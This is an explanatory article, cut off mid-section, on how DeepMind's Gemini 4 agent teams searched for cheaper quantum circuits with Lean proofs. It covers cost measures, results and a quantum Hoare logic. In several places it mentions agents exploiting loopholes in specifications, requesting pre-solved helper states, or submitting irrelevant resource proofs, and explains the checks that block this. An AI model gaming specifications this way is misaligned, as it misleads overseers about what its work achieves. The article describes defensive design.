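# How Google DeepMind organized Gemini 4 agent teams to search for quantum algorithms

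## What was announced, and the background it needs

Quantum computers calculate with quantum states instead of ordinary bits. They may one day solve some problems in chemistry, materials science and number theory that ordinary computers cannot, but the known algorithms for the most useful problems need much larger machines than anyone has built. Better hardware can narrow that gap, and so can algorithms that need less hardware, but finding such algorithms has usually taken groups of experts many years. In November 2026, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and the quantum-computing group Google Quantum AI described a way to give much of this design work to teams of AI agents. The agents had to prove mathematically that each new algorithm does its job and needs no more computing resources than they claim.

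Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) announced the work on DeepMind's website on 23 November in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and 23 colleagues (2026) had submitted a longer technical paper, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, as a preprint on 9 November. That paper describes the method and results, with most of the detail in nine appendices. The researchers also released their code on GitHub, a public software-sharing site. The release contains a library of definitions and proofs about quantum programs, the exact problem statements the agents worked from, and the solutions that passed the checks. Outsiders can therefore read what each circuit had to do and run the checks again.

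### Qubits, gates and circuits

A bit is either 0 or 1. Its quantum counterpart is the qubit, which engineers can build from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light, as the AI company Anthropic explains in *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026). A qubit can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1 at once. Two numbers called amplitudes describe it, one for 0 and one for 1. Two qubits need four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits need 2ⁿ amplitudes.

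Amplitudes can be negative (or complex), so two contributions to the same outcome can cancel. Quantum algorithms depend on this. In a good one, the contributions to wrong answers cancel and those to right answers add up. The amplitudes can't be read directly. Measuring n qubits gives one string of n bits, with a probability equal to the squared magnitude of that string's amplitude, and the rest of the superposition is lost.

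A gate is a basic operation on one or a few qubits that changes the amplitudes by a fixed rule. A circuit is a sequence of gates, much as a program on an ordinary computer is a sequence of instructions. An ordinary program can check a value halfway through and skip the work that the value makes unnecessary. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* that a circuit whose input is in superposition cannot do this, because checking the value would destroy the superposition. The circuit has to contain the gates for every case, so each case makes it larger, even if that case matters for very few inputs.

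Most circuits also need extra qubits, called ancillas, to hold intermediate values. An ancilla normally has to return to its starting state before the circuit ends, because a leftover value can spoil the calculation. For example, a Hadamard gate puts a qubit that starts at 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. Applying the gate again makes the two contributions to 1 cancel, so the qubit returns to 0 with certainty. But if the circuit copies the qubit's value into an ancilla between the two gates and leaves it there, the contributions to 1 no longer cancel, because each comes with a different value in the ancilla. Measuring the first qubit then gives 0 only half the time.

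Erasing the ancilla does not help either, since the information has still leaked out of the calculation. Designers usually solve this by running the steps that produced the value in reverse, which they call uncomputing. Gu and colleagues add that temporary values occupy additional qubits until the circuit has uncomputed them. A designer must therefore choose between holding a value for longer, which takes qubits, and computing it twice, which takes gates. Much of the saving the agents found came from better choices of this kind.

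All the qubit counts in the Google results refer to logical qubits. Physical qubits are noisy, so errors would ruin a long calculation run directly on them. Error correction spreads the information of one reliable logical qubit over many physical ones. It also makes some gates require far more resources than others, including the T gate, which the researchers count. Their main measure, spacetime cost, is the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates (Q × T).

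### Agents and Lean

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code and mathematics. An agent is a language model that works through many steps by itself, writing code, running it and using the output to choose its next attempt. The agents in this project ran on Gemini 4, Google's current family of models, and their tools included quantum simulators and a proof checker. An agent team here means one or more agents that one researcher set up and ran on one problem.

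The proof checker is Lean, a programming language for stating mathematical claims and writing proofs that a computer can check. A program could test the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even on a million pairs and still leave infinitely many untested, whereas a proof covers all of them. In Lean, one person writes the claim and another person or a machine supplies the proof. A small trusted core then checks every step, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. Because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how reliable they are, Lean suits the output of language models, which can be fluent and wrong. Lean cannot check whether the claim is the one people had in mind, so a correct proof of a badly stated claim will still pass.

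### Why testing is not enough

Programmers normally find out whether a program works by running it. For most of the circuits in this project nobody can.

The obvious substitute is to simulate the circuit on an ordinary computer. A general simulator stores all 2ⁿ amplitudes for n qubits and updates them after each gate. Thirty qubits need about a billion amplitudes, which take up some 17 gigabytes at the usual precision and fit on a good desktop machine. Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed, so fifty qubits need about 18 million gigabytes. The agents' circuit for the fusion problem has 4,338 logical qubits, and 2⁴³³⁸ is a number with 1,306 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. Cleverer simulators exist, but they gain speed by exploiting special structure in the circuit, such as a small number of T gates. The new circuit for the drug-metabolism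 problem, whose figures are public, has about 1.3 billion T gates.

Existing quantum processors are too small and noisy to test the circuits. According to Anthropic, today's machines have hundreds to thousands of qubits. These are noisy physical qubits, and a single logical qubit requires many of them. Even a large error-corrected machine would be awkward to test on, because each run yields one string of bits and does not reveal the amplitudes. The requirements are also very broad. In the photochemistry problem, the circuit must be accurate to within a set error for every possible initial state of 5,616 qubits, and no list of test cases could come close to covering them all.

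Researchers often test a small version of a design, for example with ten qubits instead of several thousand, and this catches many mistakes. But approximation errors can build up as a circuit grows, and a shortcut that is harmless on a small problem may fail on the full-size one.

An important exception is circuits that compute ordinary functions, such as sums, table lookups or an arcsine, by turning each string of bits into another string of bits. An ordinary computer can follow such a circuit one input at a time, tracking n bits instead of 2ⁿ amplitudes. In October 2026, Gu and colleagues, a group from Harvard, Anthropic and the quantum-computing company QuEra, worked on circuits for functions of this kind. Language models proposed designs, and a separate evaluator verified and scored them. In seven of eight tasks, the search found designs that used both fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates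 (reversible AND operations, which are also resource-intensive) than the best earlier designs.

Gu and colleagues note that automated optimizers for general circuits have typically used a fixed list of rewrites that experts already know to be safe. These rewrites keep the circuit correct, but they also keep the search close to where it began. A proof checker removes this restriction because an agent may propose any circuit that it can prove correct. Shirobokov and colleagues take a similar view of when proof is needed. They write that numerical tests with a formal proof on top work well for the arcsine, but they regard proof as essential for general algorithms on hundreds or thousands of qubits.

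### One run, from start to finish

Researchers start a run by choosing a problem and writing a specification, a Lean file that states what the circuit must do, how large its error may be and how to count its cost. Several agent teams then search for lower-cost circuits, trying ideas in code and simulators where they can, and writing proofs in Lean. A team that thinks it has an improvement submits the circuit with a proof that it meets the specification at the claimed cost. A verifier, a program that the agents cannot alter, checks the submission against the fixed specification. Circuits that pass go into a shared wiki, a version-controlled store that also holds reusable proofs and notes on failed ideas. Every team can build on these circuits, so the next round starts from a better one. The teams also discuss unproved proposals in scheduled forum sessions called conferences. When an agent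 finds a loophole in the specification, the researchers and teams revise it and the search continues.

### The five headline results

The researchers applied this procedure to two general-purpose algorithms and three scientific simulations.

The arcsine routine is arithmetic that many quantum algorithms use to load numbers into quantum states. Parallel search is a version of Grover's algorithm that runs several searches side by side. Grover's algorithm is a quantum method for finding a marked item in an unordered collection. The fusion problem concerns stopping power, the rate at which fast particles lose energy as they pass through matter. Designers of laser-driven fusion experiments need to know it for alpha particles in hydrogen. The photochemistry problem follows a light-sensitive molecule, C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, for one femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) and treats all 47 nuclei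 and 187 electrons quantum mechanically. The circuit for the last problem estimates energies of a short-lived form of cytochrome P450, a family of enzymes that break down most human medicines.

The resource requirements of the arcsine circuits in the table, and the final qubit count for cytochrome P450, come from a news report, *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper* (Faisal, 2026). The other figures come from Shirobokov and colleagues.

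| Problem | Baseline | New result | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine | Q × T above 108 million | Q × T about 370,000 | 290× |
| Fusion stopping power | 5,650 logical qubits | 4,338 logical qubits | 11.8× in Q × T |
| Photochemistry | Q × T of 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | Q × T of 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22× |
| Cytochrome P450 | Q × T of 1.09 × 10¹² (481 qubits) | Q × T of 4.37 × 10¹¹ (333 qubits) | 2.49× |
| Parallel search | Expected search rounds of the earlier method | About 39% of those rounds, at best | Up to 2.57× |

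The last row uses a different measure from the others. Its 2.57× refers to the expected number of rounds of parallel search, where a round is one simultaneous use of the test that recognizes the marked item. You can't infer anything about qubits or T gates from it.

In the other rows, most of the reduction came from gates. The fusion circuit needs 1.3 times fewer qubits than its baseline, so its overall 11.8× reduction implies about nine times fewer T gates. For cytochrome P450, the two reductions are closer, with 1.4 times fewer qubits and 1.7 times fewer T gates. The split matters because Shirobokov and colleagues expect qubits to be scarcer than gates on early machines, and the product of the two counts doesn't show which one fell.

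The "new result" and "baseline" columns also rest on different kinds of evidence. The agents proved in Lean that the new circuits are correct and stay within their stated resource limits. The baselines for the two chemistry problems are published estimates that the researchers adjusted. For photochemistry, they lowered the estimate by applying a later improvement from the group that published it. For cytochrome P450, the best published figure was 2.26 × 10¹². They lowered it to account for recent improvements that roughly halve the resources needed, then adjusted it again because the published circuit finds only the lowest energy, while the new one must handle a range of energies. Compared with the unadjusted figure, the new circuit would appear to need about a fifth of the resources, so the adjustments made the reported improvement smaller. Faisal is still right that outside researchers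 will want to check the baselines, because the team partly built them itself and the Lean proofs about the new circuits don't establish that the old ones were the best available.

Nobody has run any of these simulations on a quantum computer, and the first error-corrected machines will probably be too small for them. Shirobokov and colleagues say their scientific circuits need further reductions of several orders of magnitude before early hardware could run them.

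## How the cost of a circuit is counted

For four of the five problems, Shirobokov and colleagues measured a circuit by its spacetime cost, Q × T, where Q is the largest number of logical qubits the circuit occupies at any one moment, including workspace.

### Why T gates count and Clifford gates don't

A T gate leaves the amplitude for 0 unchanged and rotates the amplitude for 1 by 45 degrees in the complex plane. On a bare physical qubit this is no harder than a Hadamard gate, but error correction makes it harder. The cost measure assumes a machine that uses the surface code, which protects each logical qubit with a flat grid of physical ones. The Hadamard gate is a Clifford gate, as is the CNOT, which flips one qubit if another is 1. On a surface-code machine, the control software can record Clifford gates and adjust later measurements to give the same effect, instead of carrying out the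 gates as separate steps.

An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum algorithm needs another kind of gate, usually the T gate. The surface code has no simple protected way to apply a T gate. Instead, the machine prepares an extra qubit in a particular superposition, called a magic state, and checks it for errors. It then links the extra qubit to one in the calculation and measures the extra qubit, which applies a single T gate and uses up the magic state.

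Most of the extra cost comes from preparing magic states. The older method, distillation, runs several noisy magic states through a checking circuit and discards the attempt unless the checks give the right pattern, as *A Resource Comparison of Logical T-State Preparation* (2026) explains. A newer method, cultivation, starts from one state in a small code, checks it repeatedly and then enlarges the code around it. *The limits of magic-state cultivation* (2026) describes it as one of the least resource-intensive methods known. Cultivation weakens the case for counting only T gates, because Gidney, Shutty and Jones estimated in *Magic state cultivation* (2024) that it needs roughly as many physical gates as an equally reliable CNOT, which that count leaves out.

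Cultivation may not be reliable enough for the largest circuits, though. Gidney and colleagues estimated that, with a physical error rate of one in a thousand, it can produce as few as about two faulty magic states per billion. The cytochrome P450 circuit uses 1.3 billion magic states, so a run would contain two or three faulty ones. Halving the physical error rate lowers the estimate to four per hundred billion. That would be low enough for cytochrome P450, but an average fusion run uses 106 billion T gates and would still contain about four faulty states. By these estimates, the fusion circuit would need even better hardware or some distillation in addition to cultivation.

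The other reason to count T gates is that their number determines how long the calculation takes, if the machine consumes magic states one after another at a steady rate. Q determines how much of the machine the calculation occupies, and idle qubits need error correction too. Under these assumptions, Q × T is proportional to the amount of error-corrected memory the calculation uses multiplied by its running time.

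Arithmetic circuits rely heavily on the Toffoli gate, the reversible AND, whose textbook construction takes seven T gates. Shirobokov and colleagues count four, because a circuit with a clean ancilla can write the AND of two qubits into it with four T gates and erase it later with none. To erase the AND, the circuit applies a Hadamard gate to the ancilla and then measures it. The Hadamard gate makes the result 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the AND was, so the measurement doesn't reveal the AND, which would damage the superposition. A result of 1 leaves an unwanted minus sign on the part of the superposition where both inputs were 1, and a single Clifford gate removes it.

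### The arithmetic for arcsine

The arcsine baseline is a 2018 design by Häner, Roetteler and Svore. Its two main parts are a polynomial, which takes 34,608 Toffoli gates, and a square root, which takes 75,536. Together they make 110,144 Toffoli gates, or 440,576 T gates at four each. The square root needs 245 qubits, the larger of the two peaks, so the cost is

245 × 440,576 = 107,941,120, or about 1.08 × 10⁸.

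This is a lower bound, since it leaves out the smaller blocks that choose between the two parts and combine their results. The agents' circuit contains 776 AND operations at four T gates each, plus 594 single T gates, which makes 3,698. It uses 100 qubits, so the cost is

100 × 3,698 = 369,800.

The ratio is about 292. Most of it comes from the number of gates, which fell by a factor of 119, while the number of qubits fell by a factor of about 2.5.

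### What the count includes

Measurements add nothing to the count. Where a measurement result decides which gates come next, the total includes only the branch with the highest count. If a result of 0 leads to 10 T gates and a result of 1 leads to 30, the count is 30, even if 1 rarely comes up. The total that the agents prove in Lean is therefore an upper bound for every run.

All workspace starts at 0, so a circuit has to prepare any helper state it needs, and that preparation counts toward the circuit's total. Several of these circuits use a phase-gradient state, a reusable state that lets a circuit rotate a qubit by doing an addition. In the cytochrome P450 circuit, preparing this state takes only 1,036 of the 1.3 billion T gates. But if the specification had supplied helper states without counting their preparation, an agent could have asked for one that already contained much of the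 difficult work.

The circuits must also consist of gates that the machine can apply. A rotation by an arbitrary angle becomes a sequence of Clifford and T gates that approximates it. All the T gates in that sequence count toward the total, and the approximation error uses up part of the circuit's error allowance.

The count leaves out some of the work a complete calculation needs. The fusion and photochemistry figures omit preparing the particles' initial state and reading out the answer. The cytochrome P450 figure is for one run that starts in an exact energy state. A real run would start from an approximation, and if that had a one-in-four chance of giving the lowest energy, finding it would take four runs on average. Earlier estimates for the two chemistry problems leave out the same things, so the comparisons are fair, but the absolute figures are too low for a complete calculation.

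The fusion calculation also consists of 500 runs, and the published Q × T of 4.59 × 10¹⁴ is the average for one run. The total for all 500 is about 2.29 × 10¹⁷. If a machine used one magic state every ten microseconds, an average run would take about 12 days, and all 500 in sequence would take nearly 17 years.

### Parallel search counts queries

The test that recognizes a marked item, called the oracle, could be a short formula or an enormous program, so a general search algorithm has no fixed number of T gates. Shirobokov and colleagues assume that the oracle dominates the running time, so they count only rounds of oracle queries. Each round counts as one unit, however many queries it contains up to a set limit. They don't count extra qubits or anything done between rounds.

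The score is the expected number of rounds, so a program that always runs two rounds and needs a third half the time scores 2.5. Counting the branch with the most rounds wouldn't work here, because a program that repeats until it succeeds may have no maximum. Since no other work counts toward the score, an agent can save a round by adding any amount of it. The saving is useful in practice only if running the oracle takes more resources than the added work.

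### Why the researchers multiply qubits by gates

When a circuit's score is its number of qubits multiplied by its number of T gates, doubling the qubits improves the score only if it cuts the T gates by more than half. If the researchers had scored circuits on T gates alone, an agent could have spread lookup tables over a huge number of ancillas, because a circuit with more workspace can look up values with fewer gates. Scoring on qubits alone would have rewarded circuits that store almost nothing and recompute each value whenever they need it.

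The cytochrome P450 baseline shows this trade-off between qubits and gates. The published circuit used 1,150 qubits and 9,535 Toffoli gates for each walk step, the block of operations that the calculation repeats. The researchers' adjusted baseline uses 481 qubits and 11,517 Toffoli gates. That is 58% fewer qubits and 21% more gates, so the product of the two for each step falls by almost half.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the machine. Some designs would prepare many magic states at once and apply T gates in parallel. Running time would then depend more on T depth, the number of layers of T gates that must follow one another. A thousand T gates on separate qubits could form a single layer, but Q × T charges for all thousand. (The extra equipment for preparing magic states takes up space as well, and Q doesn't include it.)

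Other designs would need less hardware for idle memory, for example by using error-correcting codes that pack logical qubits more densely. Q × T counts a qubit that only stores a value the same as one in constant use. This matters for the fusion and photochemistry circuits, where most qubits store the particles' positions or momenta and only a few hundred are workspace.

A more basic problem with the product is that halving the qubits improves it only as much as halving the gates, even though early machines have few qubits. A machine with 300 logical qubits cannot hold a 333-qubit circuit, however few gates the circuit has.

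Shirobokov and colleagues reply that their three simulations reduce both numbers, so they improve on the baselines however one weighs qubits against T gates.

| Simulation | Logical qubits | Workspace qubits (included in total) | T gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion, average run | 5,650 → 4,338 | 1,702 → 390 | 9.59 × 10¹¹ → 1.06 × 10¹¹ |
| Photochemistry | 6,198 → 6,033 | 582 → 417 | 8.04 × 10¹¹ → 1.00 × 10¹¹ |
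| Cytochrome P450 | 481 → 333 | 365 → 217 | 2.26 × 10⁹ → 1.31 × 10⁹ |

The reply is correct, but it guarantees only some improvement. The photochemistry circuit has an eighth as many T gates but only 3% fewer qubits, so it would hardly be easier to run on a machine limited by its number of qubits. The saving in qubits is small partly because the problem fixes how the circuit stores the particles, which takes 5,616 qubits before any workspace. The reply also doesn't cover T depth, the number of layers of T gates, which can rise even when the total number of T gates falls.

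### How far the circuits are from real machines

Shirobokov and colleagues use a projection of about a million operations for early error-corrected processors. The figure comes from the physicist John Preskill's proposal for a "megaquop" machine, which could perform a million quantum operations. *Beyond NISQ* (Preskill, 2025) describes circuits with around 100 logical qubits and a depth of around 10,000 steps. Multiplying those gives a million, which is roughly comparable with Q × T. The cytochrome P450 circuit comes to more than 400,000 times that million, and one fusion run to more than 400 million times.

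The researchers also compare their circuits with two larger classes of machine. They define these classes from published estimates and don't give dates for them. The medium-term class has about 10³ logical qubits and can run about 10⁹ T gates. Estimates of its upper limits range from 500 to 2,000 qubits and from 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ T gates. The cytochrome P450 circuit is within this range, as was its baseline.

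The application-scale class has about 10⁴ logical qubits and can run about 10¹¹ T gates, with upper limits between 3 × 10¹⁰ and 3 × 10¹¹. The agents' work made more of a difference in this class. The fusion and photochemistry baselines both needed more than 8 × 10¹¹ T gates, which exceeds even the highest limit. The new circuits need about 10¹¹, near the middle of the range.

Current machines are well short of all this. In November 2026, IBM (2026) announced Nighthawk r3, a processor it is designing to run 10,000 operations accurately, and said it planned to go beyond 1,000 physical qubits in 2027. In June, Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing* that Amazon's cloud division and QuEra planned to have error-corrected machines within two years.

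IBM aims to build a machine called Starling by 2029, with about 200 logical qubits and a limit of 100 million operations, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. If it arrives as planned, it will have about 60% of the qubits that the cytochrome P450 circuit needs, and that circuit's T gates alone would be 13 times the operation limit. The fusion circuit needs about 22 times as many qubits as Starling would have, and its T gates in an average run would be about a thousand times the limit. The arcsine circuit would fit easily, but it is a subroutine, and the algorithms that call it need additional qubits and gates.

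## How Lean proves that a quantum program is correct

Before Lean can check a claim about a circuit, someone has to define in Lean what a circuit is and what happens when a machine runs it. Shirobokov and colleagues built these definitions on two existing libraries, Mathlib and Lean-QuantumInfo. Mathlib is the Lean community's general mathematics library, and *End-to-End Formalization of Quantum Error Correction* (2026) describes Lean-QuantumInfo as covering the basic objects of finite-dimensional quantum information. The researchers added a language for writing quantum programs and a logic for reasoning about them, following a logic that the computer scientists Yuan Feng and Mingsheng Ying published in 2021.

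### The programming language

A program in this language has integer variables and a single register that holds all its qubits. It can assign a value to a variable, reset the qubits to 0, or measure qubits and store the outcome in a variable. It can also apply a unitary operation, which is any reversible change to the amplitudes that keeps the total probability at 1. Larger programs run smaller ones in sequence, choose between two of them, or repeat one while a test is true.

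These tests may refer only to the integer variables. A program that has to react to a qubit must measure it first.

A measurement splits the run into branches. Suppose a program measures a qubit in equal superposition and stores the outcome in x. Then x and the qubit are either both 0 or both 1, each with probability one-half. The library describes a state by listing each possible set of variable values with its probability and the corresponding state of the qubits. If a loop might run forever, these probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the difference is the probability that the program never ends.

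### Conditions between true and false

A Hoare triple consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. For an ordinary program, it means that if the precondition is true before the program runs, the postcondition is true when it finishes. For example, the triple with the precondition "x is 3", the program "add 1 to x" and the postcondition "x is 4" is correct.

A quantum condition in the library has a value between 0 and 1 in each state, where 0 means false and 1 means true. For a qubit in equal superposition, the condition "the qubit is 0" has the value 1/2, because a measurement would give 0 half the time.

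Mathematically, the condition is a Hermitian matrix A whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. If the qubits have the amplitude vector ψ, the condition's value is ψ†Aψ, where † means the conjugate transpose. For "the qubit is 0", A has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the condition's value for a qubit with amplitudes a and b is |a|², the probability of measuring 0. If the condition also depends on the integer variables, each branch has its own matrix, and the library adds up the values, weighted by the probabilities of the branches.

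A quantum Hoare triple is then an inequality. It is correct if, for every starting state,

value of the precondition before the run ≤ value of the postcondition after it.

Suppose a program resets a qubit to 0 and then applies a Hadamard gate. Whatever the qubit's earlier state, measuring it afterwards gives 0 half the time. With the postcondition "the qubit is 0", the triple is therefore correct for a constant precondition of 0.5 but not 0.6. Runs that never end add nothing to the right-hand side, so an endless loop counts the same as a wrong answer. Logicians call this total correctness.

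### Working backwards from the result

To prove a triple, the library computes the weakest precondition, which is the largest precondition for which the triple is correct. It starts from the postcondition and works backward through the program one command at a time.

Suppose the program is a single NOT gate and the postcondition is "the qubit is 0". The gate swaps the two amplitudes, so a qubit with amplitudes a and b ends with b and a. The probability of 0 afterwards is |b|², which was the probability of 1 before. The weakest precondition is therefore "the qubit is 1".

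Finding the weakest precondition of the program with the reset and the Hadamard gate takes two steps, starting with the last command. Just before the Hadamard gate, the condition has to be "the qubit is in the equal superposition that this gate turns into 0". The reset puts the qubit at 0, where that condition has the value 0.5. The weakest precondition of the whole program is therefore the constant 0.5, which matches the direct calculation.

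| Command | Weakest precondition for the postcondition A |
|---|---|
| Assign e to x | A with e in place of x |
| Reset the qubits | The value of A when every qubit is 0, as a constant |
| Apply the unitary U | U†AU |
| Measure into x | The sum of K†AK over all outcomes, where K is the matrix for the outcome and A has that outcome in place of x |
| Choose between two pieces | The weakest precondition of whichever piece the test selects |
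| Repeat a piece | The limit of the conditions for at most 0, 1, 2, … passes |

The measurement rule can turn a condition on an integer into a condition on a qubit. If a program measures a qubit and stores the result in an integer x, and the postcondition is "x is 0", the weakest precondition is "the qubit is 0".

Separately from these rules, Shirobokov and colleagues defined what each command does to a state when the program runs forwards. They then proved in Lean that the weakest precondition given by the backward rules has exactly the same value before the run as the postcondition has after it. The backward rules are therefore theorems, and people only need to check the forward definitions against quantum mechanics. To prove a particular triple, an agent shows that its precondition is never larger than the weakest one.

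That leaves an inequality between matrices, which is easy to check by calculation for one qubit. The matrices for the fusion circuit's 4,338 qubits have 2⁴³³⁸ rows, so the proof has to use general arguments about how the circuit is built.

### A loop that repeats until it succeeds

Suppose a program sets x to 1 and then, while x is 1, resets a qubit, applies a Hadamard gate to it, measures it and stores the result in x. Each pass has a 1/2 chance of ending the loop.

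The proof that the program ends uses the constant 1 as the postcondition, which any finished run satisfies. The chance of finishing is 1/2 within one pass of the loop, 3/4 within two and 7/8 within three. The weakest precondition of the loop is the limit of these values, which is 1, so the program ends with probability 1, although no fixed number of passes is always enough.

The library calculates expected cost in a similar way. A specification gives each command a price, and the library multiplies that price by the probability that the program reaches the command. If each pass costs one unit, the loop costs

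1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2,

because the program always makes the first pass, makes the second half the time, and so on. An agent needn't sum such a series for every program. The library has a proved rule that bounds the cost of a loop by the cost of one pass times the expected number of passes. If a pass takes at most 10 T gates, this loop takes at most 20 on average. The parallel-search scores are expected costs of this kind.

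### Counting gate by gate

Counting gates is simpler when a circuit has a fixed sequence of them. The library builds these circuits from nine basic gates and keeps a separate count for each type, so a specification can count T gates and leave out Clifford gates. Circuits may also contain measurements and branches, for which the library uses the worst-case rule described earlier. The number of qubits is part of the circuit's type in Lean, which ensures that every qubit the circuit uses is counted.

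Because the count for a sequence is the sum of the counts for its parts, a proof can establish the count for a repeated block once and multiply it by the number of repetitions. In the cytochrome P450 circuit, for example, 45,440 of the walk steps take 27,402 T gates each, not counting the reflections between steps. Together, these steps account for about 1.25 billion T gates, or 95% of the circuit's total.

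### Clean workspace

A subroutine that uses ancillas must perform its operation on the target qubits and return every ancilla to 0. The library defines this clean-workspace property with a family of Hoare triples, one for each condition A on the whole register. Under each triple, if the ancillas start at 0, the program must leave them at 0 and satisfy A at least as often as the intended unitary U would.

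The program must satisfy every condition A at least as often as U would. This forces the program to match U exactly, because the opposite of A is also one of the conditions. If the program satisfied A more often than U would, it would satisfy the opposite less often and fail the triple for that opposite condition.

The property rules out errors like the leftover copy in the earlier example. Two Hadamard gates in a row should leave a qubit unchanged, so if the qubit and the ancilla both start at 0, the condition "the qubit is 0" should have the value 1 at the end. If the program copies the qubit into the ancilla between the gates and leaves the copy there, both end at 0 only a quarter of the time. Measuring the ancilla at the end and flipping it to 0 if necessary leaves it clean but raises this only to a half, so the program still fails. If the program uncomputes the copy before the second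 Hadamard gate, the value is 1.

The condition A can also involve qubits that the subroutine doesn't act on, so the subroutine must not disturb their entanglement with the target. Once an agent has proved the property, it can replace one subroutine with another for the same U without redoing the proof of the surrounding circuit.

The property is exact, but most useful simulations are approximate, so the fusion specification has two requirements. The program compiled from the circuit must act exactly as some unitary W, and W must be within the allowed error of the physical process.

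### Why existing Lean tools did not fit

Lean already has tools that work out what a programmer must prove about a program, including its built-in vcgen and a framework called Loom. Both require any collection of conditions to have a smallest condition that covers all of them. Ordinary conditions meet this requirement. For example, the smallest condition that covers both "x is even" and "x is above 10" is "x is even or x is above 10".

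Two quantum conditions may have no smallest condition that is at least as large as both. For example, one condition could be half the probability of measuring 0 on a qubit, and a second could be half the probability of measuring 1. The constant 0.5 is at least as large as both in every state. So is the condition whose matrix has the rows (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6), but its value is only 0.4 for a qubit with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. No condition that is at least as large as the original two is less than or equal to both of these, so there is no smallest one.

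Loops need only the weaker property that every increasing sequence of conditions has a limit, and quantum conditions have this property. Shirobokov and colleagues therefore wrote the logic and its weakest-precondition rules from scratch.

Shirobokov and colleagues also departed from Feng and Ying in a few places. Feng and Ying's logic names quantum variables separately, whereas the library combines all the qubits into one register. This covers the same programs as long as the number of qubits is finite, but a proof about a two-qubit gate has to extend that gate to the whole register explicitly. Feng and Ying also describe the classical part of a condition as a formula of first-order logic. Shirobokov and colleagues found that an increasing sequence of such conditions may have a limit that no such formula describes, which could leave a loop without a weakest precondition. They therefore allow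 any property of the variables that Lean can express.

### Other Lean projects for quantum programs

Researchers had built similar tools in other proof checkers. These include SQIR and CoqQ in Rocq (formerly Coq) and QHLProver in Isabelle. In October 2026, several groups published work that combined AI with proofs about quantum programs.

*QEDIA* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a newer quantum Hoare logic by Ying, one of the paper's co-authors. AI agents wrote the library and proofs under human supervision. They verified eleven known programs, including the quantum Fourier transform, phase estimation and a loop that tries an operation up to N times. Each try succeeds with probability 3/4, and the agents proved that the whole loop succeeds with probability at least 1 − 4⁻ᴺ, which is 99.9% for five tries. QEDIA supports arrays of qubits, so a program can refer to "qubit number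 i" inside a loop. This is awkward in the Google library, which uses a single register.

A correct proof can still establish too little. A precondition that is 0 in every state makes a triple correct whatever the program does, so Ren and colleagues have Lean verify that each precondition is positive for some input. For their Fourier transform, a triple for each separate input string fixes the output only up to a phase, a factor that doesn't change the measurement probabilities for that input alone. If these factors differed between inputs, the circuit would give wrong results on superpositions. To rule this out, the agents also proved a triple about an equal superposition of all inputs. The clean-workspace property in the Google library already rules out such errors because it applies to every starting state and every condition.

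Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lean-QuantumAlg* that QEDIA proves no resource bounds for its programs. Their own project concentrates on connecting correctness to resource use. In their example, an agent that builds a swap of two qubits from three CNOT gates could prove that the circuit works and then, as its proof of resource use, prove that 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which has nothing to do with the circuit. Lean-QuantumAlg prevents this by deriving the success probability, the final state and the resource use from the same execution. The Google specifications also require both proofs to be about the circuit that the agent submits.

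Zhang and colleagues also bound classical processing and repeated runs, which they say earlier tools left out. But their bounds apply to every path that a program might take, so they would give no finite bound for the loop above, which takes two passes on average.

Agents used Lean-QuantumAlg to formalize nine known algorithms, from small textbook examples to quantum attacks on the RSA-2048 and P-256 encryption standards. The RSA-2048 proof draws on about 193,000 lines of code. Once someone has audited the shared framework, a reviewer has to read only about 830 of those lines (0.43%) to know what the theorem claims. Without that audit, the reviewer has to read about 4,400. These line counts don't measure how hard the definitions are to judge.

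QEDIA and Lean-QuantumAlg check known algorithms, while Shirobokov and colleagues used their library to search for new ones. Part of the difference is that a QEDIA task gives the agents both a program and the triple to prove, whereas the Google specifications leave the program blank. Lean-QuantumAlg could also support a search, since its final theorems state only that some algorithm solves the problem within the limits. Zhang and colleagues present it as a step toward AI-driven discovery but demonstrate it on existing algorithms.

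In all these projects, people take responsibility for the statement and leave the proof to a machine. In *Latency-Preserving Rewrites and Translation Validation for Dynamic Quantum Circuits* (2026), the author wrote and froze the main theorem statements before an AI prover called Aristotle proved them. K. Endo's *Reducing Trust Cost in Quantum Application Development Using AI* (October 2026) uses the same division to lower the human "trust cost" of AI-generated circuits. Shirobokov and colleagues say their workflow mirrors Endo's division, though they describe the period's AI-assisted formalization in general as verifying already known algorithms.

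## What the researchers contributed

A Lean proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, so much of the human expertise in this project went into the specifications. Shirobokov and colleagues write that they put their domain knowledge and design decisions there instead of giving the agents hints during a search. The fusion problem shows how much physics a specification has to contain.

### The fusion specification

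The aim of the fusion calculation is to find the stopping power of hydrogen, but Lean can only check exact statements about a circuit. The researchers therefore had to define what the circuit should do to its qubits. They started from a model that Nicholas Rubin and colleagues published in 2024. (Rubin is also one of the researchers on the new paper.)

The model is a cube of hydrogen about 0.7 nanometers wide, with 216 fixed protons, 218 electrons, and one alpha particle that flies through. The alpha particle has two positive charges, so the total charge is zero. A particle that leaves one side of the cube re-enters from the opposite side, which lets the small cube represent a larger piece of material.

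The specification describes each moving particle by its momentum in three directions. For an electron, each of these is a whole number from −31 to 31, which takes six qubits, one for the sign and five for the size. The alpha particle has a wider range and takes eight qubits per direction. Together the particles need

3 × (218 × 6 + 8) = 3,948 qubits,

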